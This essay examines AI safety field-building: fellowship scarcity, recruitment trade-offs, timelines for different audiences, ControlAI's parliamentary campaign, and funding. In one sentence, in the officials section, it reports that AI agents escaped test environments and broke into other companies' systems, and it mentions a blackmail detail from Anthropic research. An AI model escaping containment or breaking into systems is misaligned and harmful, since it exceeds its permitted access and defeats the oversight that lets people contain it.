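Places in training programmes are scarce. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, says there are "way more applicants" than places. According to a participant in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but has since accepted as few as 4.3%. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* says that about 100 mentors took about 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme, so even a small expansion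 would have needed more mentors.

The shortage of jobs may be getting worse. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that applications to be a MATS fellow are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. If those rates lasted three years, there would be about three times as many fellowship applicants per working researcher as at the start. The post argues that founders deserve more support, and its writer, who founded an AI safety organisation, admits to a conflict of interest.

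If the field grows by a quarter a year, it can't hire all of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026. A field of 1,000 people would add 250 jobs a year, and a field of 3,000 would add 750. Some fellows are still studying, and some will be counted twice because they do two fellowships. Even so, one more beginner competing for those jobs probably adds much less than a year of research for each year she is ready to work.

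Employers nevertheless struggle to fill posts. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, but 80,000 Hours says only a small fraction of applicants for such jobs usually have what employers want, especially for senior posts. The field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, so some researchers have to manage others even when they would be more useful doing research. A recruiter who finds one good manager might make room for several of the junior researchers already waiting for jobs.

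Training programmes mostly produce researchers. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 fellows in 2026 to train for anything else, such as policy or journalism. Experienced people from other fields could do many of the non-research jobs, but getting hired takes time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If transformative AI is three years away, eight months is more than a fifth of the time left.

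If other people are waiting to take a marginal researcher's job, the field loses little when she leaves it to start something new, which strengthens Bergal's case. But the case is weaker if she starts another fellowship for beginners, because that mostly lengthens the queue for jobs like hers. She would probably do more good by founding an organisation that hires people, as Hobbhahn did with Apollo, or by recruiting experienced managers.

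### If money stops being scarce

The queue could shorten quickly if organisations had more money to hire people. Another commenter on Bergal's post expects much more funding very soon, from donors connected with Anthropic and from a public increasingly aware of the risk. Good people and projects would then be in short supply, so field-builders would have to start preparing them immediately. 80,000 Hours thinks a stock-market listing by Anthropic could lead to a surge of donations, though it says this is far from guaranteed.

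More money would make recruits more valuable, but some more than others. A donor can fund a hundred junior research posts within months, but the people to supervise them take years to train, unless they come from other fields. New money might therefore first make managers and mentors even scarcer, and someone who can already lead a research team would have more reason to keep doing so.

The timing of the money also matters. If donations arrive in 2028, students who start in 2027 and need a year to prepare would be ready to use them. Students who need five years would benefit only if the money lasted until 2032 and transformative AI had not arrived by then. An organiser who counts on the new funding therefore has to be right about both the funding and AI timelines for her slower recruits to find jobs.

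### Recruits who speed up AI

Some recruits may do harm rather than good. One commenter on Bergal's post worries that field-building leads people into jobs that make AI more capable and so bring transformative AI closer. In the early 2024 survey of MATS alumni, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. Someone at MATS later commented that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs eight to one.

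Another commenter argues that even a much worse ratio might be acceptable because so few people work on safety. The commenter imagines 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each group. The programme would reduce the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher from ten to seven.

Extra capabilities researchers also bring the deadline closer, so a ratio isn't quite the right measure. If transformative AI were four years away and progress were proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, the 500 extra capabilities researchers would bring it forward by a little over two months. If all the recruits were useful immediately, safety researchers would still do about 5,700 person-years of work before the deadline, compared with 4,000 without the recruits. The recruits would have to bring AI forward by 16 months to cancel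 that gain.

Ordinary employees probably wouldn't do that, but the founders of a leading AI company might. One commenter points out that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to build a community around existential risk. The commenter thinks that if those companies count, field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far.

Bergal replies that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously. She doesn't think the companies sped AI up enough to take away much useful preparation time, and she expects that without the movement people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also argues that today's recruits can't speed AI up by much, because so many other people and so much money already go into it. This last point is the most relevant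 to a decision in 2027. Her earlier points depend on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can check.

Another commenter thinks field-building as a whole may have done more good than harm, but expects some kinds to be predictably very bad for the world. In this view, the worst kinds mostly move people into positions where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves. The best put people in positions where they have reason to help others understand what is happening, and to be accurate about it. The commenter was willing to record predictions for each kind but didn't say publicly which programmes belong to which. Bergal accepts that someone can distrust some kinds of field-building and still support others.

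The surveys can't settle this disagreement, because they rely on people's own opinions of whether their work does good. In 2020, OpenAI was among the strongest positive influences in the results that gave some respondents more weight. Open Philanthropy explained that OpenAI's employees tended to receive high weights and to say that their employer had increased their positive impact. The commenter might count the same careers as harm. Even people who stay in safety research may not be a benefit, since one critic of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes that much past safety research sped up AI by making it easier to sell.

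### Bad introductions and missed dates

Recruiters can also do harm by taking people away from other good work. One commenter has met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asks why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another commenter, who disagrees, knows two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do work on AI risk that the commenter considers exceptional. Experienced people can therefore switch successfully, but the multiplier argument leaves out what they give up. The good these doctors would have done in medicine should be subtracted from the value of recruiting them.

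Bergal worries that field-builders may misrepresent the main ideas, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who then make the field worse. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative. Her best guess is still that the overall record is very positive. 80,000 Hours also thinks harm is much rarer than benefit, and that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so those put off by a bad impression may be undercounted.

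Many academics were suspicious of AI safety until recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to meeting "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which reports her remark, says that funders, researchers and company staff often work and live close together, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. The criticism is harder to dismiss as hostile because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

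Recruiters can make this worse by choosing people who already agree with them. In its summer 2026 application, MATS scored applicants partly on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. But a programme that ignores applicants' beliefs about AI risk may end up with researchers who don't care about it. One critic of MATS claims that half of its recent graduates couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

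Predicting an early date can also damage trust. If the researcher tells her students in 2027 that transformative AI will arrive by 2029, and it doesn't, some may stop believing her about the risk as well as the date. Those who left their degrees because of the prediction would have the most reason to resent it. Nobody seems to have measured how much a missed date reduces trust, but Ord expects the public to treat a named year as a promise.

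This would hurt her only if AI came late, which is also when her students would have had time to do the most good. She can easily protect herself by giving them a range of dates and a plan that still makes sense in 2035.

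## Which audiences and activities suit which timelines

A plan that makes sense if transformative AI arrives in 2035 may be useless if it arrives in 2028, because the people field-builders work with take anywhere from a few weeks to ten years to have an effect. A member of parliament can question a minister the week after a briefing, but a fourteen-year-old who reads about AI risk has to finish school first. The delays in the table are rough judgements based on a few careers, programmes and campaigns.

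| Audience | How contact leads to an effect | Rough delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils | Interest, then a degree and training | 5–10 years, occasionally under one | A few life stories and comments |
| Undergraduates | A student group, then a research programme or policy work | 1–5 years | Career histories, with few records of dropouts |
| Graduate students and professors | They redirect research they already know how to do | 6 months to 2 years | Publications by selected fellows; little on professors |
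| Mid-career professionals | They do a familiar job for a new employer | 3 months to 2 years | Individual cases |
| Officials and journalists | A speech, article or amendment, and later perhaps a law | Weeks to months; years for a law | Counts of meetings and signatures |
| General public | Opinions change, then voters press politicians | Minutes for an opinion; unknown for policy | Experiments and view counts |

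If transformative AI is two years away, an organiser can expect useful work from experienced professionals, officials, journalists and some graduate students. With five years, many undergraduates could contribute too, but most school pupils would still be studying or training, since that usually takes them five to ten years.

### School pupils

A sixteen-year-old who discovers AI safety in early 2027 and takes a three-year degree will be ready to work in the field in about 2032. Neel Nanda took around seven years after first encountering it at 14. The only evidence that pupils can be much faster is a comment, made without examples, that some take less than a year.

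Programmes for pupils are also expensive. In the 2023 model built for the Center for AI Safety, a ten-day high-school programme produced about a thirtieth as much research per dollar as a university group. A book or video costs far less per person and can still prepare someone for a university group. Max Nadeau and Adam Kaufman, for example, were already worried about advanced AI when they arrived at Harvard.

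### Students and professors

A weekend retreat can change a student's plans, though not always by much. In late March 2026, the MIT and Harvard groups held one for students from other universities, graduate students, people changing careers, and staff from AI companies, nonprofits and government. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8, a Carnegie Mellon student who attended, describes arriving with the view that the world wouldn't end in five years and that students should build solid foundations. In many of the talks, speakers warned that AI might automate research within two or three years. The student still planned on graduate school afterward, but was considering working in industry or at a nonprofit first and wanted to do more outside research right away.

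Organisers can also help members who are nearly ready by telling them what to apply for. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, credits students in the Harvard group with pushing him to apply for programmes and making sure he "didn't get lost along the way". This takes an organiser minutes and could bring a capable student's first useful work forward by months.

Graduate students and professors need a different approach, since they already have their own research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* suggests sending them papers close to their field, telling professors about relevant funding, and visiting their office hours if they don't answer emails. A professor who becomes interested can redirect a project and may take on students in the subject. Professors can also help in smaller ways much sooner. According to the guide, student groups have helped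 persuade some to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk.

### How a student group can plan for an early deadline

The guide, from early 2025, advises groups to concentrate on people who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years, that is, by 2027 or 2028. An organiser who applies the same test in early 2027 is looking for people who will be ready by 2029 or 2030, which would be late under the November forecasts.

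It recommends selective courses for highly skilled participants and small gatherings instead of large events, because new members tend to be about as capable as the members they meet. This approach saves the organiser time but gives complete beginners little chance to show what they can do, and a tight-knit group can become insular.

The guide steers some technical students towards governance, partly because governance has less earlier research to learn than technical safety, which has less than an established field such as physics. Students can test whether they like policy work by answering a government request for comment, and the guide advises them to focus on one to three questions.

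Organisers who already do impactful research should protect their time for it. The guide tells the others to ask whether they could become impactful researchers within two to three years. If they could, they should run study groups on subjects they need to learn anyway.

The guide still recommends keeping groups going, even if transformative AI is probably near, because new capable students arrive every year and AI may take longer than expected. Finding a successor for a group is also much easier than restarting one that has closed. If a proper handover takes 20 hours and a restart takes 200, the handover saves time on average when there is more than a 10% chance that somebody will want the group back. These figures are invented, but the real difference could easily be larger, because a new founder would also have to win back members and the university's trust.

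Leaders should start the handover well before they graduate. They should give possible successors increasing responsibility, since some of what a leader knows is hard to write down. They should also leave a record of passwords, duties, and past successes and failures. It is a warning sign if students have to ask the current leaders to find out how to join the leadership.

A surviving group could be useful on short timelines too, because it can support students who are frightened by AI and could organise quickly after a serious accident, when politicians might be unusually willing to act. But according to the guide, groups with money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, are not allowed to lobby or engage in politics. An organiser who wants to keep a group running for future campaigns should read the grant agreement first.

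### Recruiting without a community

Some student group organisers have proposed recruiting for particular jobs instead of building general communities. They argue that few members will ever get AI safety jobs, so organisers waste much of the time they spend on socials and discussions. An organiser could instead find the few students with the right skills, send them to an existing online course and help them apply for work.

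The main objection is that organisers can't reliably tell in advance who those students are. Ordinary AI clubs also thrive at many universities, although most of their members never get a top AI job. Students who meet every week can keep one another committed, as the Boston students did, which an online course is less likely to do.

The proposal makes most sense for graduate students when time is short, because they have already shown what they can do. A community is more useful for undergraduates, since a first-year student has no such record and may need several years of encouragement. If transformative AI arrives soon, it would cut those years short.

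### Mid-career professionals

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post from summer 2026, argues that the usual fellowships suit beginners and put off established people. Few managers will leave a secure career for a large pay cut and a three-month programme with no job at the end. The post proposes three steps:

1. Organisers invite people with strong records to a short workshop, instead of waiting for applications.
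2. A grant supports those who decide to change careers.
3. Advisers help them find a job, or match them with a co-founder.

Its model is Praxis, an event where champion debaters did some reading and attended two days of talks. The organisers used a decade of competition results to choose whom to invite. They are now helping interested participants apply for roles, so it is too early to count career changes.

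The post estimates that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could give experienced people a reasonable grounding in AI safety. One commenter doubts this is enough for most roles, except perhaps operations. The commenter also thinks some obstacles usefully screen out uncommitted people, and worries that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. The commenter says someone who expects AI to start improving itself very soon might accept long-term damage to the community in exchange for quick help, but should make that choice consciously.

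The objection is most serious for people who will set an organisation's direction. An accountant or events manager can do a lot of good without strong views on AI, and the field is short of such people. Hiring them can still be slow. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months. So a workshop in early 2027 would probably produce its first useful work in the second half of the year or later.

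### Officials and journalists

The best-documented attempt to reach officials is the UK campaign by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she and her colleagues began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Staffers and MPs warned them that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues and support grew faster.

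*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 politicians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by May 2026. About three staff did most of the work, in just over 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed on after a meeting. The paper compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest, but lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They also count 16 months from December 2024, whereas García Martínez's earlier start would make it about 20.

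Some signatories did more than sign. Within two years of the first briefing, peers had held two debates and MPs had proposed giving ministers the power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills of this type very rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it and that the government called a ban the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also says the bill is unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

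The campaign wasn't the only possible cause of the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* points out that the bill followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning on 30 November that AI had reached a tipping point also has more than one possible cause. He cited the government's own AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions his conversations with the heads of AI companies. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before May, so it may have helped prompt the warning, but neither account credits campaigners.

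Laws usually take longer, even when a campaign succeeds. In lgonza's comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask took 18 months to get a climate bill into the government's programme and three and a half years to get it into law. The campaign had over 100 staff and about 200,000 letter-writers, and it worked on an issue most people already accepted. An organiser who expects the deadline in 2029 should probably ask officials for decisions they can take under existing powers. A campaign for new legislation makes more sense if the deadline is 2031 or later.

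New campaigns may not be able to repeat ControlAI's early success. Leicht argues in *No more neutral experts* that safety advocates used to gain influence because few other people could explain AI to policymakers, and that they have lost this advantage now that policymakers know about AI. If he is right, a newcomer in 2027 will need more than a clear briefing to gain influence. ControlAI already has supporters who can make introductions, so an experienced communicator might achieve more by joining it than by founding a rival.

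There is less evidence about journalists. A reporter who understands AI can publish within days, even while on a training programme such as the Tarbell Fellowship. The Guardian helped ControlAI's campaign by covering its hundredth supporter. Nobody seems to have measured how much reporter training affects what officials later do.

### The general public

Videos can reach millions of people within weeks, especially if organisers work with creators who already have an audience. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), ControlAI reports just over 8,000 total views for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views. The Frame Fellowship trains experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they make must be about AI's effects on society.

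View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and chasing views can distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the newspaper that one video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. The word "murder" came from a detail in Anthropic's research paper, but people who saw only the title may have learned little about the experiment.

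Experiments give better evidence of changed opinions. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study didn't test how long this lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same happened here, the lasting rise would be about 3.4 percentage points.

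More recent tests also measure immediate reactions. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, found that one message in favour of safety rules appealed to men and women on both the left and the right. The message starts with familiar worries such as jobs and children, moves on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raises the danger that AI itself might pose to humanity. That order fits a Seismic Foundation finding, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI.

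*Effective AI Outreach* argues that shorter timelines make persuading the public the most urgent work in AI safety. The post cites a pilot study of 100 people in which short explanations increased concern about AI and support for regulation. The result supports the claim that opinions can change quickly, but it doesn't show that governments respond in time.

ControlAI's email campaign gives a rough idea of how much public pressure can achieve. Its UK subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with nearly one for every two meetings with politicians who weren't already supporters. Each email took ControlAI's staff much less time than a meeting, and the emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet.

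*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that politicians who already accept the case for regulation need organised voters behind them before they can take the political risk of acting. If so, a movement might have little visible effect for years and then matter a great deal after an accident. That is some reason to build one early, but it also makes progress hard to check before transformative AI arrives.

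### What funders and organisations chose

Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on both direct work and field-building. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its capacity-building team gave away a little over $150 million in 2025, so even if the $351 million included all of that, most of the money went to other work.

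Some of Coefficient Giving's newest projects suit a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon. Project Tailwind looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations, many of whom Coefficient Giving thinks already work at leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. But it considers most of its work worthwhile even if AI takes longer, and most of its AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates.

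Its field-building priorities are similarly mixed. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asks for workshops for policymakers and journalists, programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco area, and retreats where students meet people who work in the field. She still considers university groups extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* also invites ideas for other professions, such as a retreat for law students or a conference for economists.

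80,000 Hours recommends field-building as a career and says it may be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact. It says several projects have grown from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two. It also expects AI progress to make field-builders' social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable, which would make field-building a safer choice than junior research if AI soon does much of the research.

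Timelines have influenced some of these choices. Coefficient Giving created Claire Zabel's team to plan for AI arriving within a few years, and Georgia Tech's organisers decided to spend less time training new undergraduates. Other changes have different causes. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he turned to public communication because the field now had plenty of research and too few people to explain it.
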